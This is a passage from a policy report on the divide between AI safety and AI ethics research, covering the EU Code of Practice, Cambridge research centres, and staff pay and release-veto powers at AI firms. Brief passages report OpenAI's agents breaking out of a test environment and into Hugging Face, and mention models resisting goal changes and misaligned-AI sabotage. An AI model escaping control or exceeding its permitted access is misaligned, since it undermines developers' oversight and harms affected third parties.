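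CDT's better argument was that discrimination can meet the drafters' own test. It cited research showing that larger models could be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even though they understood the dialect better. A harm that grows with a model's capabilities is hard to dismiss as unrelated to them. This evidence covers one kind of prejudice, so it supports assessing discrimination case by case more than putting every kind on the compulsory list.

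The legal reading alone also doesn't explain the change between drafts, because the drafters had already considered "specific to high-impact capabilities" in the second draft and still included discrimination. The make-up of the group doesn't explain it either, since the same 13 people presented both drafts. Commercial and political pressure may have contributed. The joint letter said the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues recalled a workshop where someone argued for lighter requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. Both accounts come from opponents of the draft. The chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in a statement with the final text, but did not say what had changed their minds about discrimination.

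The dispute was not simply between safety researchers and ethics researchers. The joint letter's signatories included The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that also campaign on the safety of advanced AI. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), criticised the draft for keeping two of what it called "the most problematic categories of systemic risk", and worried about the burden on smaller developers.

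### What the final Code requires

The final text of July 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), partly met the objections. It kept the same four compulsory risks but dropped the optional list. Companies must now follow a set process to look for other systemic risks and draw on examples that include non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The text also lists "discriminatory bias" as a possible source of systemic risk, along with a model's tendency to resist changes to its goals.

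Suppose a company releases a very capable model that can work out people's religion from their ordinary writing. Hundreds of firms build recruitment software on it, and employers use the software to turn away Muslim applicants. The Code takes the company through these steps:

1. **Does the chapter apply?** Yes, if the model has systemic risk and the company has signed the Code. A company that has not signed must still assess systemic risks under Article 55, but can propose its own method.
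2. **Is this one of the four compulsory risks?** Probably not. Harmful manipulation means distorting what people believe or do, whereas this software sorts applicants without influencing them. If someone used the same profiles to target Muslims with false voting information, it would count.
3. **Must the company consider the risk?** Yes. It has to list risks that could be systemic, drawing on the examples of non-discrimination and privacy. It must also take account of known incidents and relevant information from the AI Office or the scientific panel.
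4. **Is the risk systemic?** The company checks the conditions in Article 3(65). Hundreds of firms use the model, so the harm can spread at scale and probably has a significant impact on the market. The remaining condition is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
5. **What follows?** If the company finds that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable. If not, it can stop there, but has to describe in its report to the Office how it looked for such risks.

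The outcome depends on the comparison in step 4. Suppose the new model correctly identifies the religion of 90 out of 100 applicants, while older models identified 55. The ability is then largely new, and the company would struggle to argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models. But if older models already identified 88, the company could argue that employers could do nearly all of this before, even though the applicants would be just as badly off as in the first case.

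Ordinary bias is even less likely to pass the test. A small, old model may be just as capable of ranking CVs lower because of foreign-sounding names, but a newer one might affect far more people because so many firms use it. The test suits the risks safety researchers study, such as help with designing a weapon, because these tend to grow with a model's abilities, while many of the harms ethics researchers study grow mainly with the number of people exposed.

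The Code therefore always requires the company to consider discriminatory profiling, but not always to assess it fully. The company first judges whether a full assessment is needed, and it has a reason to decide against one because that costs less. The Office can challenge that judgement, and the Code requires companies to resolve doubts about the list of risks in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is.

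The second draft put discrimination on the main list but excluded intentional misuse, so the category would not have covered employers who deliberately turned away Muslims. The final Code is stronger in this respect because it has no such exception.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office could not enforce the rules for models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, and the Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) also describes new complaint channels for the public, businesses that build on models, and whistleblowers. A rejected job applicant could in principle use the public channel if the complaint concerned something within the Office's powers.

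The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, so the threat concerned a loss-of-control problem. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, had complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

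Protection for rights has moved more slowly. In May 2026, negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, to August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

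The delay weakens the drafters' argument that other parts of the AI Act would deal with discrimination. In the recruitment example, the software's makers do not yet have to meet the high-risk rules. Even once those rules apply, a private supermarket chain using the software would not normally have to carry out an Article 27 assessment. That requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses in credit and insurance. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection do apply, but a rejected applicant may never find out that software guessed their religion. The drafters could not have known about the delay in March 2025, because the Commission did not propose it until that November.

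The Omnibus strengthened protection elsewhere by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The third draft of the Code had made it optional for model providers to consider these risks. The ban again treats a threat to rights as a matter for the rules on finished products.

### Joint work or a division of labour

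The joint legal task has mostly produced a division of labour, close to compartmentalized coexistence. The Office's safety unit identifies systemic risks, its compliance unit handles investigations and sanctions, and national authorities do most of the work on rights. Safety researchers study all four compulsory risks, though manipulation also interests ethics researchers.

The drafting history is better evidence for this than the organisation chart, because it records what happened when the two subjects competed for a place on the same list. But it is weak evidence about relations between colleagues. The outside experts who wrote the Code did not share a workplace with the Office's staff, and lawmakers had already given most of the rights work to national bodies before the Office hired many of its specialists. Staff in the two units could have little reason to write a test together even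 if they respected each other.

The chairs' advice on the Office's future would widen the gap. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to expand the safety unit to 100 people and to recruit leading technical experts as the UK institute had done, but they did not ask for more rights specialists. They also wanted the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", which would make it easier for companies to set ordinary bias aside.

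The Code contains one rule that could bring the two communities together. Companies must staff their tests with people who combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, shown for example by a relevant doctorate or three years' experience in the field. If a company finds that discriminatory profiling is a systemic risk, the team that evaluates its model needs someone who understands discrimination. Otherwise, it can keep a team of engineers and weapons specialists. Even without changing its own units, the Office could influence whom companies hire by challenging a company's decision that profiling isn't a systemic risk.

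## University centres that study both existential risk and AI ethics

University researchers depend on funders and on colleagues who are free to ignore them, but no minister or product manager decides what they study. The University of Cambridge has long tried to bring AI safety and AI ethics researchers together. Its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped to found the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which now does much work on AI ethics. The two centres have worked together since 2015, and both joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023. A few people account for most of the recorded joint work, and most of it predates the institute.

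### A centre for long-term risk that took up injustice

The philosopher Huw Price, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees founded CSER in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. In 2015 its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped develop a proposal for a second centre, which the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded with £10 million over ten years. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the new centre would have "the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at its core", with a broader remit than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. He gave autonomous weapons as an example of a near-term problem and did not mention bias or discrimination.

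When CFI opened in October 2016, it studied subjects from both communities. Price's undated newsletter article, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, mentions projects on aligning AI with human values, on making machine learning fair and interpretable, and on AI and democracy. By September 2026 the emphasis had moved towards ethics. *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, a University of Cambridge fundraising page, lists feminist AI, "AI-amplified injustice" and algorithmic transparency among CFI's subjects, but neither value alignment nor superintelligence. The page is written for donors and includes only a selection of CFI's work, and CFI still employs people who work on advanced AI. The shift may also have had little to do with Cambridge, since ethics research was growing in many places.

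This history complicates the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. In Cambridge, concern about the long-term dangers of AI attracted funding for a centre that went on to study injustice. Ethics research gained if the trust would otherwise have spent the £10 million on a subject other than AI, but it may have lost if the trust would otherwise have funded a rival proposal about AI's present harms.

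### Integration or an umbrella

The new institute also took in the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), which both develops and studies AI systems. Accounts of the launch differed on how closely the centres would work together. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity* described "integrating" the three centres, and CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) described the institute's mission as to "integrate rather than separate insights" from different disciplines. CHIA described a looser arrangement, in which the centres "continue work in their respective areas" under a "useful umbrella structure" and start new collaborations when they see an opportunity.

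The statements are compatible, but they set different standards. Integration should lead to posts, degrees and projects shared between centres. An umbrella could work as intended without any of these.

Dorian Peters, then an associate director of CFI, said at the launch that academia could be "riddled with tribalism" but that "we just don't have that", and hoped the launch would "integrate all the centres even more". Peters was describing colleagues at CFI, in an article the University of Cambridge published to promote the institute. The comment is a participant's account of good relations between disciplines, and doesn't show how existential-risk researchers and ethicists from different centres got on. The Institute for Technology and Humanity now says it fosters collaboration "by co-locating these Centres", but gives no figures.

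### Joint programmes, posts and papers

CFI and CSER's main joint project is a programme called AI: Futures and Responsibility. Ó hÉigeartaigh took over its leadership as CSER entered its 2019–2024 funding period, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes in *Fundraising Success*. The programme studies how AI might have "long-lasting or extreme impacts on society", looks for ways to reduce the risks and works with policymakers to implement them. This scope gives more room to safety researchers' concerns than to ethics researchers', because it covers much of what safety researchers do but includes discrimination only if its effects are severe or long-lasting.

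There is little sign of joint appointments. In May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* page listed 27 people: 20 at CFI, five at CHIA and two at CSER. Each appeared under a single centre, although the institute's co-directors, Stephen Cave and Anna Korhonen, also lead CFI and CHIA respectively. The page omitted Charlotte Hammer and Alexandru Marcoci, two of the six new faculty members the institute had introduced in October 2025. Each centre had recruited two of the six, and none held a joint post.

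Research topics overlap between the centres more than staff appointments do. Marcoci, at the existential-risk centre (CSER), studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. Umang Bhatt, at CHIA, has worked on making AI systems transparent, fair and accountable. The Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once ran CSER, only under CFI.

The scientific panel that advises the EU AI Office has 60 members, including three from CFI (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo) and two former members of CFI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. CFI's choice of these researchers suggests that it does not want only critics of present-day AI. CSER's researchers also study pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and volcanoes. The division between AI safety and AI ethics therefore falls partly within CFI, which makes it a better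 starting point than its parent institute for a researcher looking for a shared workplace in Cambridge.

The institute's teaching is divided largely by centre. When the institute launched, CFI already ran a part-time master's course in AI ethics and society, and had just started a second degree on the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. CHIA was planning degrees that would give technical students, in Korhonen's words, "expertise in ethics from the other centres". The institute now offers degrees in AI ethics, global risk and resilience, and human-inspired AI, which match the subjects of CFI, CSER and CHIA. Students may still attend lectures by staff from another centre, and reading lists and timetables would show how often they do. The University of Cambridge's 2026 advertisement *Teaching Associate in AI and Society/Ethics* was for a post at the institute as a whole. Its preferred specialisms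 included critical technology and political economy, which are closer to the ethics community's roots than to the safety community's.

People from both centres have written papers together, but the examples are few and old. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave wrote about the divide in 2019, when one was executive director of CSER and the other worked at CFI. In 2020 Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's Shahar Avin and four others wrote a report on threats to informed decision-making in democracies. The topic suited joint work because false information online worries both communities. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* cites the report. The Institute for Technology and Humanity news page also listed separate work in autumn 2023, first an introduction to existential risk studies and, a month later, a collection of essays on feminist AI.

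These examples cannot show how common joint papers are. A proper count would compare the years before and after November 2023, using each author's main centre at the time. Printed affiliations alone would mislead, because a paper written by one person who works for both centres would look like a collaboration. It would also help to repeat the count without Ó hÉigeartaigh, since the link between the centres would depend on him if most of the joint papers disappeared.

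The joint proposal, the joint programme and both joint publications came before the institute, so it cannot have caused them. More likely, people who already worked together found it easy to join a shared institute. The centres have since kept their own identities, and in August 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity home page still described three centres with three missions. In November CHIA signed a three-year agreement with a science and policy centre at Caltech in California, with plans for student exchanges and more joint research. CHIA (2026) described researchers from Cambridge and Caltech who, despite the distance, already met regularly and shared projects through a climate laboratory. The institute has published no comparable agreement between CHIA and the two centres that share CHIA's building.

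### Reasons for each community to read the other's work

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed that "presentists" and "futurists" reconcile around their shared interest in AI. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) gave each group a more practical reason to take the other seriously. It argued that people who worry about the long term should pay attention to current problems because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could change what happens later, and that people who work on current problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

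The argument about today's policies is the more convincing of the two. Suppose a country passes a law that lets independent auditors inspect welfare software for bias. Ten years later it has trained auditors with legal powers, and it could send them to inspect a model that might help someone build a weapon, unless the original law covers only welfare software, in which case the government would have to pass a new one first.

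Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected early AI policy to shape later policy, and in the EU it did. The AI Act began as a law on finished products, which later gave the drafters of the Code of Practice one of their reasons for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list for models. The early choice helped to keep safety and ethics apart.

Their other argument works only for readers who trust the forecasts. Some ethics researchers think predictions of very powerful AI are hype, so they would gain nothing by planning around them. And a reason to read another group's papers isn't necessarily a reason to share a budget with it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price, a former academic director of both CSER and CFI, concedes that resources are limited but recommends a "joined-up approach" to avoid "inefficient specialisation". This saves money when both groups would otherwise build the same thing, such as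 software for testing models, but much less when one project needs interviews with benefit claimants and the other needs a computing cluster.

*Bridging the gap*, a later paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas in Cambridge's repository, recommends something less demanding, an "incompletely theorized agreement". This is a legal term for people settling on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. The critics of the 2023 pause letter came close to this when they supported its call for watermarks, as did the mixed group of organisations that signed the joint letter about the EU Code. Such agreements are easiest when both sides can have what they want. They offer little help to a committee that can list only four risks, because its members have to consider their reasons in order to rank the risks.

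### Four dimensions in place of two camps

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of CFI questioned the division between "near-term" and "long-term". They found that writers used the terms inconsistently, sometimes defining one by when a problem would arise and the other by how advanced the AI would be. They replaced the division with four dimensions, each a spectrum.

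Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality. A narrower version of their question is whether software that screens job applications today will leave one ethnic group poorer than others in fifty years.

| Dimension | The choice it describes | Where the question falls |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI or much more advanced AI | Current, because employers already use such software |
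| Impacts | Immediate effects or effects far in the future | Far in the future |
| Certainty | Well-understood effects or speculative ones | In between: researchers can measure who is turned down today, but not what lost wages will do to the applicants' grandchildren |
| Extremity | Effects of any size or mainly very large ones | Fairly large if most employers buy the same few programs, but far short of extinction |

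The question is both near-term and long-term under the old labels, because of the software and its effects respectively, so researchers in either camp could easily leave it to the other. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field had neglected such questions for this reason, and described most of their own research as addressing them.

The scales also show that whether research concerns the present or the future is a poor way to distinguish the two communities. Whether an AI agent could escape its developer's control is a typical safety question. Since OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, that question has concerned current systems and immediate effects, so it is nearer the present on the impacts scale than the question about job applications.

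The first two dimensions describe what people study. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and extremity more as reasons for studying it, and suspect that the tension between them is a main cause of the divide. The largest possible disasters tend to be the most speculative, so a researcher who wants both solid evidence and enormous stakes usually has to trade some of one for the other.

Prunkl and Whittlestone hoped to prevent disputes like one from 2016, in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey of experts who did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. If both sides had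 stated those beliefs first, they could have argued about them directly.

Clearer labels will not settle every disagreement, however. If CFI could afford only one new researcher, it might have to choose between the question about job applications and the one about escaping agents. Everyone on the panel might agree where both belong on all four scales. But one member might think researchers owe most to people who are badly off now, while another thinks the number of lives at stake should decide, and the scales provide no way to weigh these views. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge such moral differences and ask researchers to state them openly. Doing so could make disagreements more honest, but not necessarily friendlier. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not test whether people who used their scheme argued less.

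They also placed research groups on a chart of the first two dimensions. They put the AI Now Institute at the near end of both and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI among the long-term impacts, while CFI covered a much wider range than either. They relied on their own judgement rather than a count of publications, and one of them worked at CFI. CFI's wide range on the chart does fit the breadth of its staff and projects.

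*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) recommends separating the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. The four dimensions help mainly with evaluation. They do little to address the worry that talk of extinction strengthens technology executives, because executives can benefit from such talk even when researchers have described the risk accurately.

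Other Cambridge writers developed a research programme for the neglected middle. The Trust & Technology Initiative essay recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead. Researchers who study only current harms tend to react after the damage, as happened with racial bias in software that advised on parole. Those who study only human-level AI have trouble telling anyone what to do now. The essay suggests that effects 5 to 15 years away are close enough to predict and still early enough to change. AI has since advanced so quickly that forecasting 15 years ahead looks much harder than it did then, but researchers still risk acting too early or too late.

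### Who pays for each centre

CFI's Leverhulme grant funded the centre as a whole. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected it to create about ten postdoctoral posts in several disciplines at Cambridge and its partner universities. With such a grant, a director can employ a value alignment specialist and a literature specialist without finding a funder who wants both. Other grants paid for specific projects. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, for example, funded a study of how different cultures imagine AI, according to the University of Cambridge.

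The ten years were due to end around October 2026, and that September the university was looking for "philanthropic donors and companies" to support CFI. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a sample from November 2026, includes two grants for CSER and three for CHIA but none for CFI. CFI may have unlisted grants, since researchers have to ask for missing ones to be added. If CFI comes to depend on project grants, it will probably find broad research harder to fund, since most such grants support one question at a time.

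CSER has long relied on a mix of donors. For 2019 to 2024 it combined a grant from the Isaac Newton Trust with money from philanthropists and foundations. Its donors included the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which support work on existential risk, and the Grantham Foundation, which supports environmental protection. The two CSER grants in the 2026 sample are for work on infectious disease and the consequences of lethal humidity, not AI. Having donors with different concerns helps to keep CSER's agenda broad, which leaves fewer of its researchers available to work with CFI on AI.

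Industry provides part of CHIA's funding. The institute announced its first funding partnership with Google in October 2023, a month before it opened. If CFI also finds company sponsors, its ethics researchers will face a version of the problem at Anthropic, where the organisation that pays for the research is also its subject. The problem would be milder at CFI because the researchers would work for a university rather than for the sponsor.

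### Oxford and Toronto

Oxford had separate institutes for the two subjects. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers studied existential risk until it closed in April 2024. The Institute for Ethics in AI continues under Edward Harcourt, whose field lies between ethics and the philosophy of mind, according to Oxford University's *Professor Edward Harcourt*.

The Future of Humanity Institute was connected to AI ethics research through Cambridge. Bostrom headed CFI's Oxford branch when the Leverhulme Trust awarded its grant, and Prunkl worked with a colleague at CFI on the paper about the four dimensions, one of the best-known proposals for bridging the divide. The two worked at different universities, though CFI's funding had already connected their institutions. By September 2026, Cambridge listed only Imperial College London and Berkeley as CFI's partners.

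Interest in the subject continued at Oxford after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. Anders Sandberg, formerly of the institute, is research lead of an Oxford discussion programme called Technology, Computation and Superintelligence. Its 2026 series included Bostrom on life after superintelligence and sessions on elections and democracy. But a series of talks offers fewer jobs than an institute, and the closure left Oxford's existential-risk researchers without their main employer. At Cambridge, some existential-risk researchers hold posts in a centre that also teaches AI ethics. That may make them harder to remove, but two universities are too few to establish this. The Future of Humanity Institute also attributed its closure to administrative difficulties with its faculty, which a mixed institute could have had too.

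The University of Toronto has brought AI safety and AI ethics researchers together in a single institute, the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, created with a 2019 gift from Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. Its members have included David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who has worked on alignment at Anthropic, and Karina Vold, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of AI and came to Toronto from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The first director, Gillian Hadfield, is a legal scholar and economist who treats alignment partly as a question about how societies make and enforce rules. Most of the institute's researchers also belong to ordinary university departments, where they teach and apply for promotion, so they may see more of colleagues in their own discipline than of each other. The membership list doesn't show how often researchers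 such as Duvenaud and Vold work on the same problem.

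## Unequal pay, staffing, computing power and authority within one employer

University researchers can take their projects to outside funders, but at a company or government institute both communities depend on the same managers for posts, pay and equipment, and those managers may favour one community over the other. People usually suspect that they favour safety researchers. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a governance researcher who said of a conference meant for both communities that "the safety groups have money and presence".

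Whether the same is true inside a single employer depends on what counts as status. An outsider with the right records could check six things:

- Headcount: how many people work mainly on each subject.
- Pay: what the employer offers for posts that need the same skills.
- Computing power: what share of the chips each team gets, and how often managers refuse its requests.
- Reporting line: who manages the team, and whether that person also runs research, products or lobbying.
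- Power to delay a release: whether the team can hold up a model or only advise.
- Freedom to publish: who must approve the team's papers, and how often they refuse.

These measures can give different results, because a large team may have no say over releases while one well-placed person has a great deal. The table applies them to the companies and government bodies in the earlier cases. A dash means there is no public evidence about either community.

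| Employer | Headcount | Pay | Computing power | Reporting line | Power to delay a release | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 90 in the responsibility unit, which did both kinds of work | — | — | Responsibility unit in global affairs; research teams in DeepMind | Thresholds for severe risks; an ethics team once stopped releases | — |
| Anthropic | Nine in Societal Impacts in 2025; safety staff unknown | Societal posts advertised above a safety-related one | No fixed share for the Anthropic Institute | Societal Impacts in the Institute; alignment team outside it | Policy covers catastrophic risks only | Staff on both sides have aired unwelcome findings or views |
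| OpenAI | About 16 AGI safety staff in 2024; one ethicist, not replaced in 2026 | — | 20% promised to a safety team, reportedly never delivered | Safety teams under the vice president of research and safety | Safety group advises; leadership decides | Three safety researchers dismissed over alleged disclosures |
| Microsoft | Ethics team cut from about 30 to seven, then closed | — | — | Ethics specialists moved towards product teams | Thresholds for severe risks since 2025; an ethics team's warning did not stop an earlier launch | — |
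| Meta | — | — | — | Ethics team moved between departments, then dispersed | Thresholds for severe risks since 2025 | — |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, with no split by subject | Known for a societal-impact engineer only | — | A research director for each side in 2024 | None for either | Some work unpublished; subjects unknown |
| NIST | — | — | — | Separate units | None for either | Reports on testing with users continue; some model reports stopped |
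| EU AI Office | Over 40 of 140 in the safety unit; rights specialists unknown | — | — | Separate units | Can restrict models, but discrimination must first count as systemic | — |

Eighteen of the table's 48 cells are empty, and many of the others cover only one community. Only Anthropic has public pay figures for both safety and ethics posts. NIST and the EU have official pay scales, but these don't show which grades staff in each community hold. Nobody outside these organisations can compare how much computing power the two communities get.

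### What responsible AI staff told interviewers

Interviews cover some of what the table leaves out, though mostly on the ethics side. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) is based on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, mainly in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI without a team. Eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and many of the volunteers struggled to get credit for it in performance reviews. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had found possible bias in models that were about to launch.

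Most of the organisations acted when outsiders pushed them. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings what would happen if the investigative news site ProPublica found out. Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, which produced a recommendation that people at several levels of a company should be able to veto a project.

Staff still had no such veto a few years later. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues held 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who worked on responsible AI. Product teams were usually friendly and agreed in principle, but ethics staff could not require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade people one at a time. One ethics worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Academics had repeatedly criticised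 one large technology company's algorithms for racial bias, but a director there told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team.

Persuasion depends on personal connections, which frequent reorganisations broke. One intern had three bosses in three months. Persuasion also puts the risk on the person who raises a problem. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection. Interviewees said the risk was greater for colleagues from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

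Both studies are now dated, since Rakova and colleagues did their interviews three years before ChatGPT. They also depend on who was willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or their employers' lawyers. Those who refused may have had worse experiences, or may have been more cautious.

The complaints have continued, however. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, and more than 120 of them report that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Managers tended to assign engineers to building models first, and design and policy jobs were often insecure. Product teams set deadlines that sometimes left time for only a shallow bias check. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more dedicated jobs, but staffing was still far below that of model development.

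These studies all compare ethics staff with product developers. A fairness specialist who loses an argument with a product manager clearly has less power than the manager, but an alignment researcher at the same company might have lost the same argument. Most of the studies predate generative AI or don't cover it. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

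### The few studies that include safety staff

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, come closer to the missing comparison. They interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or near red teaming. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been doing this work for less than a year. Resistance and inertia inside their organisations made the testing less effective, much as Ali and colleagues had found for ethics work. The similarity suggests that people whose job is to find fault with colleagues' products face these obstacles whichever community they belong to. But these testers dealt mainly with harmful content, which interests both communities, so the study provides little evidence about people who work on alignment or weapons.

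Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, about 71 per cent of them in universities. Respondents rated how much a lack of funding had held back their research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical researchers averaged 2.1, sociotechnical researchers 2.2 and governance researchers 2.6. Ratings for funding, time and access to participants did not differ significantly between the disciplines.

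That is compatible with the remark about money and presence, because a safety group may have plenty of money for computing and none for a user study. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 neuroscience study after losing a grant. The survey also cannot show how one employer divides its budget, and only one of the 17 people Bo and colleagues interviewed worked in industry.

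Researchers could compare safety and ethics staff directly by asking both groups at the same company the same questions about budgets, promotion and authority. Getting access to company staff is difficult but possible. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), research scientists at leading AI companies agreed to talk anonymously about sensitive subjects, including how their employers decide to deploy models.

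### Salaries at Anthropic

A rough comparison of Anthropic's job advertisements shows higher pay for two societal impacts posts than for a technical post that called for some familiarity with AI safety research. *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), posted in March, listed a salary of $350,000 to $850,000 a year. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* (2026), posted the same day, listed $350,000 to $500,000. The range for the technical post was $315,000 to $340,000.

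This is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic pays people less for studying society, but it doesn't show that the company pays them more. The date of the safety-related advertisement is uncertain, and pay has risen quickly. In an earlier advertisement for a Societal Impacts research scientist, Anthropic offered $280,000 to $425,000, so the top of the range has since doubled. A fair comparison would need an alignment post of the same seniority, advertised in the same month.

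The work had changed as well as the pay. The earlier job involved studying AI's effects on society and reporting the findings to product and policy staff. According to Anthropic, the scientist hired in 2026 would use what people do with Claude to improve the model itself, and would test whether the model's answers are safe and in line with its constitution. Some of the extra money may be for machine-learning skills that the earlier job needed less.

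Differences in skills complicate any comparison of pay between safety and ethics teams, because companies pay machine-learning engineers more than social scientists whatever the subject. Suppose an employer pays every engineer $400,000 and every social scientist $200,000. Its safety team has nine engineers and one social scientist, so average pay there is $380,000. Its ethics team has three engineers and seven social scientists, so the average is $260,000. The $120,000 gap comes entirely from the mix of professions.

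Comparing engineers only with engineers would remove this effect, but it could also hide a real difference in status, because someone decided that the ethics team should have only three engineers. If the team had asked for more engineers and managers had assigned them to build models instead, as Deng and colleagues report, then the mix of professions is a sign of the team's low priority. The UK institute's technical allowance presents the same problem because it rewards technical skill whatever the subject.

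### Which risks can hold up a release

A company may pay its ethicists well and still ignore them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to stop a release from the power to warn, audit or recommend. They would believe a company's claim that someone can stop a release only if the company named that person, gave the date the arrangement began, published a number that others could check, and either showed that someone had used or tested the power or admitted that nobody had.

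OpenAI's arrangements would not pass. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs, company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework mainly covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. According to The Decoder, a model that reaches "high" capability in one of these areas must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" capability must have them during development.

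Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, and AI that automates research. The policy leaves other concerns to Anthropic's rules for users and to its societal-impacts research. That research can inform a decision to launch a model, but it is not a requirement for launch.

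| Type of risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Manipulation of users | No separate threshold | No threshold | Threshold |
| Discrimination | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Suppose that a week before a launch, testers at OpenAI find that the model can guide a beginner through making a known pathogen, and that it ranks job applicants lower if their names sound foreign. The pathogen finding goes to the Safety Advisory Group, and if the group puts the model at the high level, the framework requires safeguards before release. The hiring fault starts no such process. Whoever found it may well get it fixed, but would have to convince the people in charge of the product, as the ethics staff in Ali and colleagues' study had to.

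The frameworks may also affect how safely staff can object. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to letting staff report possible breaches anonymously to a designated officer. This protected employees who thought the company had skipped a test of a model's weapons-related capabilities, but employees worried about bias could not use it in the same way, because ignoring bias would not have breached the policy.

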